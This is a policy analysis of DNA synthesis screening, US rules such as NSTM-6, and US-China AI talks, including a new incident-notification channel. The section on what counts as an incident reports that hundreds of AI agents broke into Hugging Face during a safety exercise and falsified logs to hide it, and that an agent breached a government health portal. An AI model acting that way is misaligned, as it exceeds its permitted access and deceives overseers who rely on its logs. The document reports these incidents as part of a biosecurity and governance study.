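A customer orders DNA by sending a company a text file with the sequence. *Gene Synthesis Security* (2024), by NSCEB, a commission that advises the US Congress on biotechnology, outlines what a careful company does with the order. *Mechanisms and applications of gene synthesis screening* (Wang, Sun and Zhang, 2025), a Chinese-language review from Tianjin University, gives more detail.

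1. The company compares the sequence with a database of sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins.
2. It checks the customer. Signs of a legitimate buyer include a known institution, a stated purpose, approval from the institution's biosafety staff and earlier publications.
3. If either check raises a warning, an employee examines the order and asks the customer for more information.
4. If doubts remain, the company declines to make the DNA and may report the order to the authorities.
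5. The company keeps a record, so that investigators can later find out who ordered what.

A company needs to check both the customer and the sequence. A vaccine researcher may have a good reason to order a sequence that would be alarming from a stranger, and an order from a reputable institution isn't necessarily harmless. Software does most of the sequence screening, but it also flags many harmless genes that come from dangerous organisms, and employees have to clear those by hand.

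Advocates value screening DNA orders because, as Christine Wormuth of NTI describes it, buying synthetic DNA is the point "where digital ideas become physical reality". Until then, a pathogen designed with AI is a file, as easy to copy as model weights. The company that turns the file into DNA sees both the design and the buyer, and it can decline to fill the order.

*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), from the Washington think tank IFP, assesses more than 200 other points at which a government might intervene, from pipettes to safety cabinets, and finds none as promising as DNA synthesis. An order for DNA can reveal a lot about what the buyer intends, unlike an order for pipettes, which reveals almost nothing.

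In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an obvious interest in a safeguard that other companies would run, but leaders of American DNA manufacturers, which would have to do the screening, signed too.

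### An important input, with exceptions

IFP says that almost every route to engineering a pathogen that could cause a pandemic requires synthetic DNA or RNA. That claim covers only engineered pathogens. Someone who steals a culture from a laboratory or finds a dangerous organism in nature may not need to order any DNA, and the sender of the 2001 anthrax letters did not. IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used synthetic DNA to build a biological weapon.

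Screening therefore matters more when a biological design tool proposes a sequence that doesn't exist in nature than when a chatbot helps someone grow an organism he already has. Somebody has to make the new sequence, and a company that screens orders may see the request, whereas growing the organism doesn't involve a DNA company.

Synthetic DNA is the closest thing in biology to a necessary input, but it is much easier to multiply than uranium. A thief who steals one kilogram of highly enriched uranium has far too little for a bomb, and guards may catch him when he comes back for more. A laboratory can copy a small amount of DNA many times over, so screening has to work before the first delivery because recovering the DNA afterwards may achieve nothing.

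Some of the strongest advocates of screening are already looking beyond DNA. Writing for Sentinel Bio, the non-profit behind IFP's strategy, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) announce a second programme for contract laboratories and suppliers of live pathogens in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*. They also say that screening could become less robust than they had hoped, in which case they would give it a lower priority.

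### The 34 percent and the 80 percent

In DNA synthesis, the custodians are companies. ChinaTalk writes that China has about 34 percent of the world's DNA synthesis providers, but gives no source. IFP gives 33 percent for a narrower group, the roughly 200 companies that make gene-length DNA, which is longer and harder to produce. China's share is smaller when more kinds of companies are counted.

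| What is counted | Worldwide | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies making gene-length DNA | About 200 | 33% | 25% |
| Companies making any custom DNA in the country | About 340 | About 22% | About 32% |
| Value of the market, 2023 financial year | 7.16 billion yuan | About 13% | Not given |

The second row comes from a world map by IBBIS, a biosecurity organisation in Geneva. Namdeo and Ameneiros (2026) report in *India's DNA synthesis landscape* that the map lists 111 such companies in the United States, 77 in China and 31 in India, and that India's 31 are about 9 percent of the total. The other figures in that row are calculated from these. More than 700 companies sell custom DNA if resellers and distributors are included.

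The third row comes from Zhang (2025), *Governance of Dual-Use Risks of Synthetic Biology*, a presentation by one of the Tianjin reviewers. The row probably measures what customers in China buy, which would understate how much Chinese companies sell abroad. The 34 percent is therefore a reasonable figure for makers of long DNA, but it doesn't show that a third of the world's DNA comes from China.

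The other common claim is that companies with about 80 percent of the world's capacity already screen. ChinaTalk uses it to argue that screening can't be much of a burden. The figure probably comes from an estimate that NTI published while it was still developing the Common Mechanism, a free screening tool that IBBIS now runs. NTI estimated that IGSC members had 80 percent of the market, not of capacity, and inferred that about one order in five went unscreened. That inference requires that companies outside the consortium never screen and that their orders are worth as much, on average, as those of members.

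The estimate is also several years old, and nobody seems to have repeated it. For *Screening State of Play*, Kane and Parker (2024) approached 56 DNA providers and other interested organisations about their practices, and only 18 gave an interview or written answers. Fourteen of the 18 were IGSC members and another was the IGSC itself. Researchers know very little about companies other than those that volunteered to screen.

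IFP's strategy also uses an 80 percent figure, as a target for 2030, but it is a share of companies, not of the market. According to Wang and colleagues, the IGSC has about 40 members. Even if all of them made gene-length DNA, they would be only a fifth of the 200 companies that do, so holding 80 percent of the market would not mean that the industry had reached the target.

Like the Russian institutes, DNA synthesis companies are clear custodians, because they have managers and a government can tell them what to do. They also hold nothing dangerous until a customer orders it, so a burglar would find only chemicals and machines, and refusing an order leaves nothing to guard. An AI developer can't return to that position once it has published its model's weights.

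DNA synthesis companies are private, unlike the Russian institutes, so a government has to regulate a competitive industry with small margins, whereas Moscow could instruct an institute it owned. Van der Kley (2026), in *Voluntary Weapons Control*, argues that states have shown little interest in regulating technologies like DNA synthesis because biological weapons have been ineffective on the battlefield. That may explain why companies had been screening for more than fifteen years before any government seriously tried to require it.

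### What a rival could count

Two governments that each require screening could report either the share of their companies that screen orders or the share of orders screened. ChinaTalk considers the share of orders more accurate, but companies don't like to disclose order data. The share of companies is easier to report but can mislead, because a country with many tiny providers may look worse than it is. The IGSC figures show how much the two measures can differ.

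Counting also depends on companies telling the truth, because suppliers vouched for themselves under the 2024 US framework. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *List of Framework-Attesting Nucleic Acid Synthesis Providers & Benchtop Manufacturers* collects their statements for buyers. Wang and colleagues counted a little over ten companies, in the United States, Germany, Austria and elsewhere, that had made such a statement by September 2025.

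Test orders are better evidence. A tester orders a sequence that a careful company ought to question and sees whether the company ships it. In 2025, according to IFP, its writers had a short fragment of a dangerous virus's genome delivered to their shared office without being asked any questions. A study that year suggested that many providers shipped such material without adequate checks. Critics disputed its methods, but IFP says several unpublished studies, done with industry and government, support the general finding.

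Even a small number of test orders can be informative. Suppose testers choose 30 companies at random in one country and all 30 stop the order. If one company in ten would have missed the order, the chance of this result would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent. A rival could run the test by mail, without visiting a site. The two governments would have to agree to it first, because an unannounced test by a foreign government would look much like an attack.

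Checking conflicts with one part of IFP's strategy. IFP wants attackers to be unsure which companies screen, so it opposes public lists of those that do. A national total without company names would preserve that uncertainty. Nuclear cooperation had some of this tension as well. Nobody published a list of badly guarded buildings, but American officials could share one with the Russians who ran them.

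### Price, delay and whose list

The sequence check costs very little, and IFP says no provider can now credibly call it too expensive. Customer checks cost more. IFP cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer, while an AI-assisted check cost $1.18 and was at least as accurate. Delays mostly affect flagged orders. ChinaTalk points out that ordering DNA takes days while developing a drug takes years. A short wait for a few customers would therefore hardly slow the industry.

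Screening may be less attractive to an individual company. NTI notes that as DNA gets cheaper, the fixed cost of screening takes up a larger share of what a provider earns. Zhang reports that companies in China have very low margins, can make an order in about a day but often take longer to screen it, and worry about the economic effect of a mandate. ChinaTalk argues that big companies would not volunteer to screen if it hurt them, but this is only partly convincing, because a big company spreads the cost over many more orders than a small one.

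IFP reports a British estimate, from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe, that each £1 spent on compulsory screening would save society £3.50, with a net gain of £150 million a year. If both figures have the same basis, screening would cost about £60 million a year and save about £210 million. In the payoff example's terms, *d* is 3.5 times *c*, so Britain should go ahead alone unless what it loses to rivals, *r*, is more than 2.5 times the cost of screening, which seems unlikely. But estimates of benefit depend heavily on the assumed chance of a deliberate pandemic, which nobody knows.

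The customer check may be the larger competitive disadvantage for Beijing. Wang and colleagues explain that under the American guidance, companies should check buyers against US lists of restricted foreigners and use a US export-control list to decide which foreign orders are sensitive. A company in China that adopted the whole system could have to refuse a Chinese university because Washington had restricted it. Wang and colleagues also worry about order data leaving China. They want China to build its own screening system quickly while helping to write international standards.

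The objection is reasonable but applies to only part of the process. Some free screening tools run on a company's own computers, so no order has to go abroad. Two governments could also share a list of dangerous sequences and keep separate lists of suspicious customers. The International Organization for Standardization published a standard for synthetic genes in 2024, which might give them a starting point that neither side wrote. Wang and colleagues say that countries still have to agree on how to apply the standard to screening.

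### The rules in December 2026

The United States has the most developed screening rules, which depend on federal funding. Under the 2024 framework, researchers with federal life-science grants were to buy DNA only from companies that screened. In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace the framework. ASPR, part of the health department, then promised an update on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* once a new version was ready.

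Meanwhile, the old framework was scheduled to change on 13 October 2026. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that, until then, a sequence was "of concern" if its best match was a pathogen or toxin on a government list, unless an unregulated organism had the identical sequence. From that date, companies were also to screen for sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, whatever organism they came from, and to check shorter stretches of DNA.

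A function test is better in principle because a harmful sequence may not resemble anything on a list. But it is much harder to apply, since nobody has a record of what every sequence does. Ram (2026), writing eleven days before the change, noted that the guidance meant to make the test workable had still not appeared.

On 5 November, 23 days after the change was due, the White House replaced the framework with a new policy, NSTM-6, which NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes. Recipients of federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, RNA and the machines that make them only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must check every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA) with software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They must also confirm that their customers are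 legitimate, report suspicious orders to the authorities and keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will maintain the list of worrying sequences and the method for recognising them, so it now largely decides how to balance resemblance and function. It will also test suppliers instead of relying on what they say about themselves. Someone who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027, and NIST's work depends on Congress funding it.

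NSTM-6 does not cover private companies and individuals who take no federal money. A terrorist is unlikely to have federal funding, so the policy would constrain one only if suppliers decided to screen everyone. NTI expects that suppliers with both federally funded and private customers may do so, but that those with only private customers have little reason to.

Two bills would close this gap. One is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 with Senator Amy Klobuchar as its Democratic sponsor. According to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*, the bill would have the Commerce Department require screening of orders and customers. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of federal biosecurity powers.

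ChinaTalk reports that the House version, H.R. 10197, keeps compulsory screening and a federal list of sequences but drops the testing centre and the review. Its sponsors introduced it on 31 August, and it went to the Energy and Commerce Committee (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10197 (119th)*, 2026). Bills will lapse if Congress has not passed them by early January 2027, and NTI is already asking for a single merged bill early in the next Congress.

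Other governments are moving in the same direction but have not got much further. Britain published guidance in 2024 for suppliers and users of synthetic DNA, and IFP says Britain's biological security strategy now treats mandatory screening as a priority. The EU's Biotech Act is mostly about reducing regulation but includes screening as a security provision, and New Zealand has introduced legislation. In September 2025 Wang and colleagues found no national law that expressly required companies to screen, and in June 2026 IFP said there was still no mandate in operation.

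China has no such mandate either. Article 63 of its Biosecurity Law directs government departments to monitor activities that could serve bioterrorism, including making and transferring organisms and technologies. Wang and colleagues note that the law also makes organisations that work in biotechnology responsible for identifying risks, and they suggest screening as a way to meet that duty. Officials could probably require screening without a new statute.

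Screening practices vary among Chinese companies. BGI, a large genomics company, joined the IGSC in 2017, and GenScript is also a member. Zhang's survey of the industry, which ran until March 2025, found that companies used several kinds of software and different minimum sequence lengths for screening, and that some updated their databases only once a year. Reviewers often lacked expertise and relied too much on the customer's identity. Companies also applied lower standards to domestic orders than to international ones. The findings are qualitative, so they don't show how common each weakness is.

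Chinese DNA suppliers have a commercial reason to screen foreign orders more carefully than domestic ones, since foreign customers and export rules demand it. But this leaves China less protected against an attacker who orders DNA inside China than some foreign countries are against one who orders it from China. Closing the gap is therefore in China's own interest, which makes screening a good candidate for demonstrated cooperation.

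### Benchtop machines and unfamiliar sequences

Some laboratories make DNA in-house on small benchtop machines, so no outside company sees an order. The 2024 framework covered the sale of these machines. NSTM-6 goes further and requires the machines to block any job that a verified screening service has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. IFP argues in a separate report that modern cryptography could make screening possible even on machines without an internet connection, and recommends a security certificate for them.

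According to ChinaTalk, these machines are still far from being able to print a pathogen, and large companies keep a considerable advantage in cost and in the length of DNA they can make. That seems right for now, but the machines are improving. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing them.

Technical progress is also weakening screening in other ways. Monrad and colleagues report that, because of advances in the six months before they wrote, screening only gene-length DNA is no longer enough, which supports the American decision to include shorter pieces. Namdeo and Ameneiros describe work by Microsoft researchers and others in which AI design tools produced altered proteins that existing screening software might miss. Developers then updated the software, which substantially improved detection, but some of these sequences may still get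 through.

A door that was thick enough to protect nuclear material in 1995 was still thick enough in 2005 if it was maintained. But DNA screening software needs regular updates because the designs it has to recognise keep changing. Two governments that agreed on a screening standard would therefore need to revise it together every year or two.

### The least careful supplier

Screening by one DNA company does not offer a guarantee comparable to removing uranium from Kazakhstan, because a customer the company turns away may find another supplier. According to ChinaTalk, a single poorly regulated supplier can become the loophole that defeats the system for everyone.

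IFP rejects this view. Buyers who don't know which companies screen risk being refused and reported to the police, which will deter some of them altogether. To illustrate the effect of that uncertainty with invented numbers, suppose companies that screen stop 90 percent of dangerous orders and the rest stop none.

| Companies that screen | Buyer picks at random, one try | Buyer picks at random, two tries | Buyer knows who doesn't screen |
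|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 82% succeed | 97% | 100% |
| 50% | 55% | 80% | 100% |
| 80% | 28% | 48% | 100% |
| 100% | 10% | 19% | 10% |

The last column is ChinaTalk's case, where only full coverage helps. The second column is closer to IFP's. Whether a buyer gets one try or two depends on what happens after a refusal, so reporting refused buyers matters a great deal. In IFP's model, which also allows for deterrence and repeated attempts, screening does almost nothing until about half of companies do it, after which the benefit grows quickly.

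How the buyer chooses a company also matters. Suppose that IGSC members are a fifth of companies with four-fifths of the market, that only they screen, and that their screening misses 10 percent of dangerous orders. A buyer who chose a company at random would then get through 82 percent of the time. A buyer who chose as ordinary customers do, in proportion to market share, would get through only 28 percent of the time.

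IFP supports its argument with the example of LoJack, a hidden car-tracking device that cut thefts sharply in American cities although fewer than 2 percent of cars had one. The comparison is weaker than it looks because professional thieves steal many cars. If 2 percent of cars have a tracker, a thief who steals 100 has an 87 percent chance of taking at least one that does. A terrorist may need only a few orders and may not care much about being caught afterwards. Deterrence therefore probably works less well on terrorists than on car thieves, which makes screening coverage more important.

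Nuclear security had the same weakness as DNA screening. One unguarded site could undo the work done at all the others, because a thief needed only about 8 kilograms of plutonium for a bomb. In 2000, after seven years of work, about two-thirds of the Russian buildings that needed new security systems still lacked them. Few people now think that work was pointless, so the least careful supplier alone is not a good reason to dismiss DNA screening.

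The two cases differ more in how long security gains last. A reactor whose highly enriched fuel has been removed can't supply a thief next year, even if a new director neglects security. A DNA company can stop screening when its margins shrink, and a new company can open without ever starting. An unguarded store also held a limited amount of material, and a thief had to get into it, while a careless supplier can ship DNA to any number of customers. The nuclear teams could finish once they had worked through a list of buildings, but regulators will have to keep checking DNA companies for as long as people buy DNA.

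DNA synthesis is also less concentrated in two countries than highly enriched uranium is. Russia and the United States hold about 93 percent of the world's highly enriched uranium, while American and Chinese companies make up 58 percent of those producing gene-length DNA, by IFP's count. Even perfect screening in both countries would therefore only just reach the level at which IFP's model shows a rapid improvement. Adding the EU brings the share to about 70 percent. India has the third-largest number of companies making custom DNA and, according to Namdeo and Ameneiros, does not require them to screen domestic orders.

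Purchasing rules may bring screening to some of these countries sooner than diplomacy. Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that conditions on access to the American market could spread screening around the world. IFP knows of a German company that adopted a better screening tool because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants.

This incentive depends on foreign companies being able to sell to Americans, and Washington is restricting Chinese biotechnology companies for reasons other than screening. Legal 500's *The Double Helix Bind* (2026) reports that the White House budget office was due by 18 December to publish its first list of "biotechnology companies of concern" under the BIOSECURE Act, which limits federal purchasing from such companies. If the list came to include Chinese DNA manufacturers, they would lose a commercial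 reason to meet American screening standards.

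## What the United States and China have agreed

Talks on AI between the United States and China have led to a dialogue, a promised channel for reporting incidents, and assurances that people will stay in control of weapons. Neither government appears to have publicly raised DNA screening in those talks, though either could require it at home without the other's agreement. American and Chinese experts have agreed on much more about biology, but their agreements are not binding.

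### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 that their officials would discuss AI, and delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to the White House, the Americans raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither side announced an agreement or a second round. In November 2024, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Zheng Lefeng calls the Lima understanding largely symbolic but takes it as evidence that the two countries can agree about risks neither could accept.

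The talks restarted under President Trump. In May 2026 he went to Beijing, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry then announced that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue between their governments on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). An analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai noted that the earlier talks had run through diplomatic and scientific channels, whereas trade negotiators were now coordinating AI. The trade teams met often and offered a stable channel, but the analysis predicted that they would steer the talks towards trade questions such as export controls.

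On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed to Vice Premier He Lifeng that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent presented this as a line of communication, well short of a treaty. Shortly before the trade negotiators met in New York that month, Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported that Bessent expected to discuss both open-weight and closed AI models. The American trade representative said chip export controls were not part of the discussion.

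Trump and Xi approved the idea in Washington five days later. Xinhua's *China, US reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026) lists a communication channel for AI-related incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next round in November. The White House published much the same terms but called the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. China's Commerce Ministry counted the New York meeting as the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

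In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he also expected the two sides to share good practice in testing advanced models before release. In the same speech, he warned against "illusions" about their differences, according to the Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese outlet Caixin, Abiri (2026) wants the two governments to go further and discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

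The leaders met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

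That agreement is hard to assess because, as VOA notes, it does not appear in any of the written statements released after the meeting. Rediff quotes Bessent as saying both that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These are different standards, because an army could meet the second while letting AI make many smaller decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clearly defined limits, commanders under pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The Lima understanding covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments put it in writing.

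The two sides set their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News (*中美人工智慧對話 登場*, 2026). Trump and Xi also expect to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

### What would count as an incident

Events in July 2026 largely prompted the incident channel. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 AI agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, during a safety exercise and falsified logs to try to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche observes that if agents like these got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government could assure the other that it was not under attack.

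Neither government has explained publicly what would trigger a warning. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify and what each side would tell the other. The Arabic news site Arab48 (2026) reports that the White House document does not name the agencies that would run the channel.

Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government must require its own AI companies to report serious incidents before the two can agree on a threshold for notifying each other. They would probably need technical staff to apply that threshold. Since January 2026, California law has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but no equivalent federal law exists.

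Chinese commentators want firmer rules. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by 玉渊谭天 (Yuyuan Tantian), an account linked to China's state broadcaster, set out an agenda for November after the account spoke to people involved in the negotiations. The two sides would first agree on how to grade risks, then on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what should happen if one side fails to report. Penalizing a failure to report would turn the channel into contingent cooperation, which requires each side to be able to detect when the other has not reported an incident. California state senator Jerry McNerney suggested to the same account that his state could go first, because federal cooperation might be slow.

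This channel would be poorly suited to a biological attack. Doctors would probably notice the attack first, as an outbreak, and investigators might need months to learn whether the attacker had used AI, or might never find out. Triolo expects the usual trigger to be an agent breaking into websites or other online systems. Chan expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that closes a hospital. Melanie Sisson of Brookings uses a wider definition that also includes deliberate attacks using AI, which would cover bioterrorism. But a warning sent only after AI's role was proven would come too late to help.

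The channel would be more useful against bioterrorism if governments also reported near misses. Suppose a thief copied the weights of an American model that gives unusually good help with biology. Washington could not get the file back, but it could warn Beijing, which could tell Chinese DNA companies and laboratories to check their customers more carefully. Covering open-weight models, as Bessent wants, is harder because their developers can't monitor the copies. American companies keep most of their best models closed, so they would probably detect more incidents than Chinese companies, and Washington would have more embarrassing incidents to report.

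### Biology in the official texts

Neither government seems to have named AI-enabled bioterrorism in any official text about its talks with the other. Xinhua's list of the September outcomes and its account of the Shenzhen meeting don't mention biological misuse, and accounts of the White House's September text mention only risks and benefits in general. The September outcomes include items as minor as the loan of two giant pandas to Zoo Atlanta, so lack of space doesn't explain the omission.

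Before the September summit, Bessent said the two sides had discussed cyberattacks by non-state actors, according to Arab48. They therefore accept that the dialogue can cover private groups' use of AI, but their example is hacking, not bioterrorism. The Straits Times' preview of the Shenzhen talks lists bioweapons among the shared concerns, but that is the reporter's description, not an agreed agenda. Officials may have discussed biology in private.

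Before the Beijing summit, *NTI CEO Christine Wormuth on Opportunities to Strengthen Security Through Cooperation* urged the presidents to do more than they agreed to. It called on them to promote mandatory screening of DNA orders and customers, share good practice in assessing the biological risks of AI, and expand their work on keeping nuclear material from terrorists.

The nuclear request made little more progress in Shenzhen, where Trump and Xi also met President Putin. In Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the three leaders promise a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons. The declaration does not mention nuclear terrorism or the security of fissile material, although the nuclear precedent comes from cooperation among these three governments.

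### What NTI and its Chinese partner asked for

The most detailed common position on biology is a seven-point joint statement by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) and the China Arms Control and Disarmament Association (CACDA), which has close ties to the Chinese government. The statement, published by NTI, draws on Track II talks about biosecurity.

| What NTI and CACDA ask for | What the two governments have done |
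|---|---|
| Make it a shared priority to stop non-state actors misusing modern biology | Left it out of the summit outcomes |
| Join international assessments of new biological risks, including those involving AI | Planned to exchange model-testing practices, without mentioning biology |
| Invest in technical safeguards for AI in biology | Announced nothing joint |
| Require screening of DNA orders and customers | The US covers federally funded buyers; China has no mandate |
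| Help experts write joint standards for overseeing research that could be misused | Disagreed in Geneva over how to mention the Tianjin guidelines |
| Create national and international frameworks against mirror life | Announced nothing joint |
| Train younger biosecurity specialists through exchanges and workshops | Built a joint training centre for nuclear security, but none for biology |

The fourth point is the strongest because it is specific and goes beyond what either government currently requires. NTI and CACDA want screening to be "aligned with respective domestic laws and practices". That wording makes the demand easier to accept, because China could keep its own list of suspicious customers instead of adopting the US list. It also allows either government to meet the demand with a weak mandate.

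Mirror life means hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that all known life uses. NTI and CACDA agree that nobody should ever create them. None exist yet, so a ban would not force either country to give up a product or a weapon, and there are no stocks to find. Checking that no laboratory was trying to create them would be much harder. Even so, a ban would require the two countries to give up less than limits on AI models that companies already sell.

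The statement by NTI and CACDA, which they addressed to the international community, is weak evidence of their governments' views. But CACDA is close to Beijing, and it endorsed compulsory screening and the view that non-state misuse of biology deserves priority. It probably would not have done so if Chinese officials strongly objected.

### Chan's proposals and the replies

In the Brookings collection, Kyle Chan proposes three forms of cooperation. The first is common safety guidelines for deployed models, which could grow out of the exchange on testing that Bessent described. The second is sharing information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their requests and the answers they received. According to Stanciuc, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei had reported that Washington would ask laboratories in both countries to share threat information, but the September outcomes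 include no such exchange.

Chan's third proposal, an emergency line, is the one the governments have adopted, at least in outline. He wants it in case terrorists disguise an attack as the other country's work, a reason that bears more directly on bioterrorism than the governments' own. In calmer periods, officials would use the line for regular exchanges about non-state actors. He notes that both governments would also need new domestic bodies to do this work.

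Michael O'Hanlon thinks these recommendations make sense but doubts they will be enough. He thinks they will deter or detect much only if the major powers act with a shared purpose and stop using advanced technology against each other. He therefore ends his reply by urging China and Taiwan to find a form of coexistence both can accept. This is an unusual way to end an essay on AI misuse, but disputes over other issues did end much of the nuclear security work.

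Qi Haotian is more hopeful and sets three conditions. Cooperation should address specific dangers and leave political values aside, proceed in small separate steps, and not hold back development. The third condition matters most for biology. Qi wants controls aimed at clearly defined high-risk uses and objects to broad restrictions that would make it harder for poorer countries to catch up. This position would allow filters that block dangerous answers about biology but would probably rule out a general ban on publishing strong models.

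Qi also suggests that Track II participants work through scenarios together. An outbreak of disputed origin would be a good first scenario because both sides would have to decide whom they would call and what evidence they would believe, without either government having to admit anything.

### Which conditions these steps needed

Countries can set up a warning line and share practices without counting items or carrying out inspections. Both kinds of measure existed during the Cold War. Washington and Moscow set up a hotline in 1963, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon. Those agreements were meant to prevent war between the two states, and work on securing nuclear material with fences and inventories came two decades later. The closest precedent for Bessent's exchange on testing is the equipment demonstration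 that American and Chinese specialists held in Beijing in 2005.

| Step | Who must act | Can the rival check? | Cost in the competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear use, 2024 | Each state's own commanders | No | Very low |
| Incident channel, 2026 | Developers and officials | Only if the incident becomes visible abroad | Low |
| Exchange of testing practices, expected | Developers and government testers | Partly, by running the same tests | Low for refusal tests, higher for tests of dangerous abilities |
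| Human control of military decisions, 2026 | Armed forces | No | Low while the terms stay vague |

None of these steps relies on a necessary input, but the channel and the testing exchange rely on custodians, in this case the AI companies. All of the steps are possible mainly because they demand little of either country in their competition. The Shenzhen meeting went ahead despite the new American chip curbs of 16 November, which Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) describes as limits on remote access to certain advanced chips and servers.

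### A beginning, or a way to avoid one

Supporters of the dialogue can point out that nuclear cooperation also started small, at a Moscow research reactor. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, but he told a panel that talks could still help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. The channel also gives both governments a reason to make their companies report incidents, which would be worth doing even if nobody ever used the channel.

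The line could reduce the harm from a biological attack without making one less likely. If a disease appeared in one country and its officials suspected the other, a working channel and people who already knew each other might prevent disastrous retaliation. This doesn't depend on controlling AI models, so the usual objections to the nuclear comparison don't apply.

The objection is that nothing agreed so far would stop an attacker. In the earlier invented example, a hotline would lower the attacker's 7 percent chance of success only if someone who received a warning then closed an account or refused a DNA order. The American laboratories talked to the Moscow reactor institute about security and also paid for equipment that a visitor could see. By contrast, the AI dialogue has no site, no budget and, as far as either government has announced, no technical staff.

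The dialogue's place among the trade talks adds to the doubt. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the current trade truce runs until 10 January 2027. A dialogue run by the same negotiators could suffer if the truce fails. Officials who bargain over tariffs also would not know what to ask about a biological design tool. Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports that on 20 November Trump said the two countries could build safeguards together, and also that "Whoever wins SI wins". A president who believes the second statement will accept only safeguards that require almost no sacrifice.

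The critics are right about the steps' current effects but have less reason to be confident about where the steps could lead. The two governments already cooperate against one threat from private actors that depends on a physical product. According to Xinhua, their police recently worked together on several cases involving new drugs and the chemicals used to make them, and arrested dozens of suspects in both countries. Like synthetic DNA, those chemicals have many lawful uses and are sold by companies that can be located.

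However, Beijing tightened its controls on drug chemicals partly in exchange for a concession from the United States, which halved a tariff on Chinese goods in late 2025. Washington had reason to make that trade because synthetic opioids such as fentanyl were killing tens of thousands of Americans a year. It would have to decide how much to offer for a Chinese screening mandate when AI-enabled bioterrorism has, as far as anyone knows, killed nobody.
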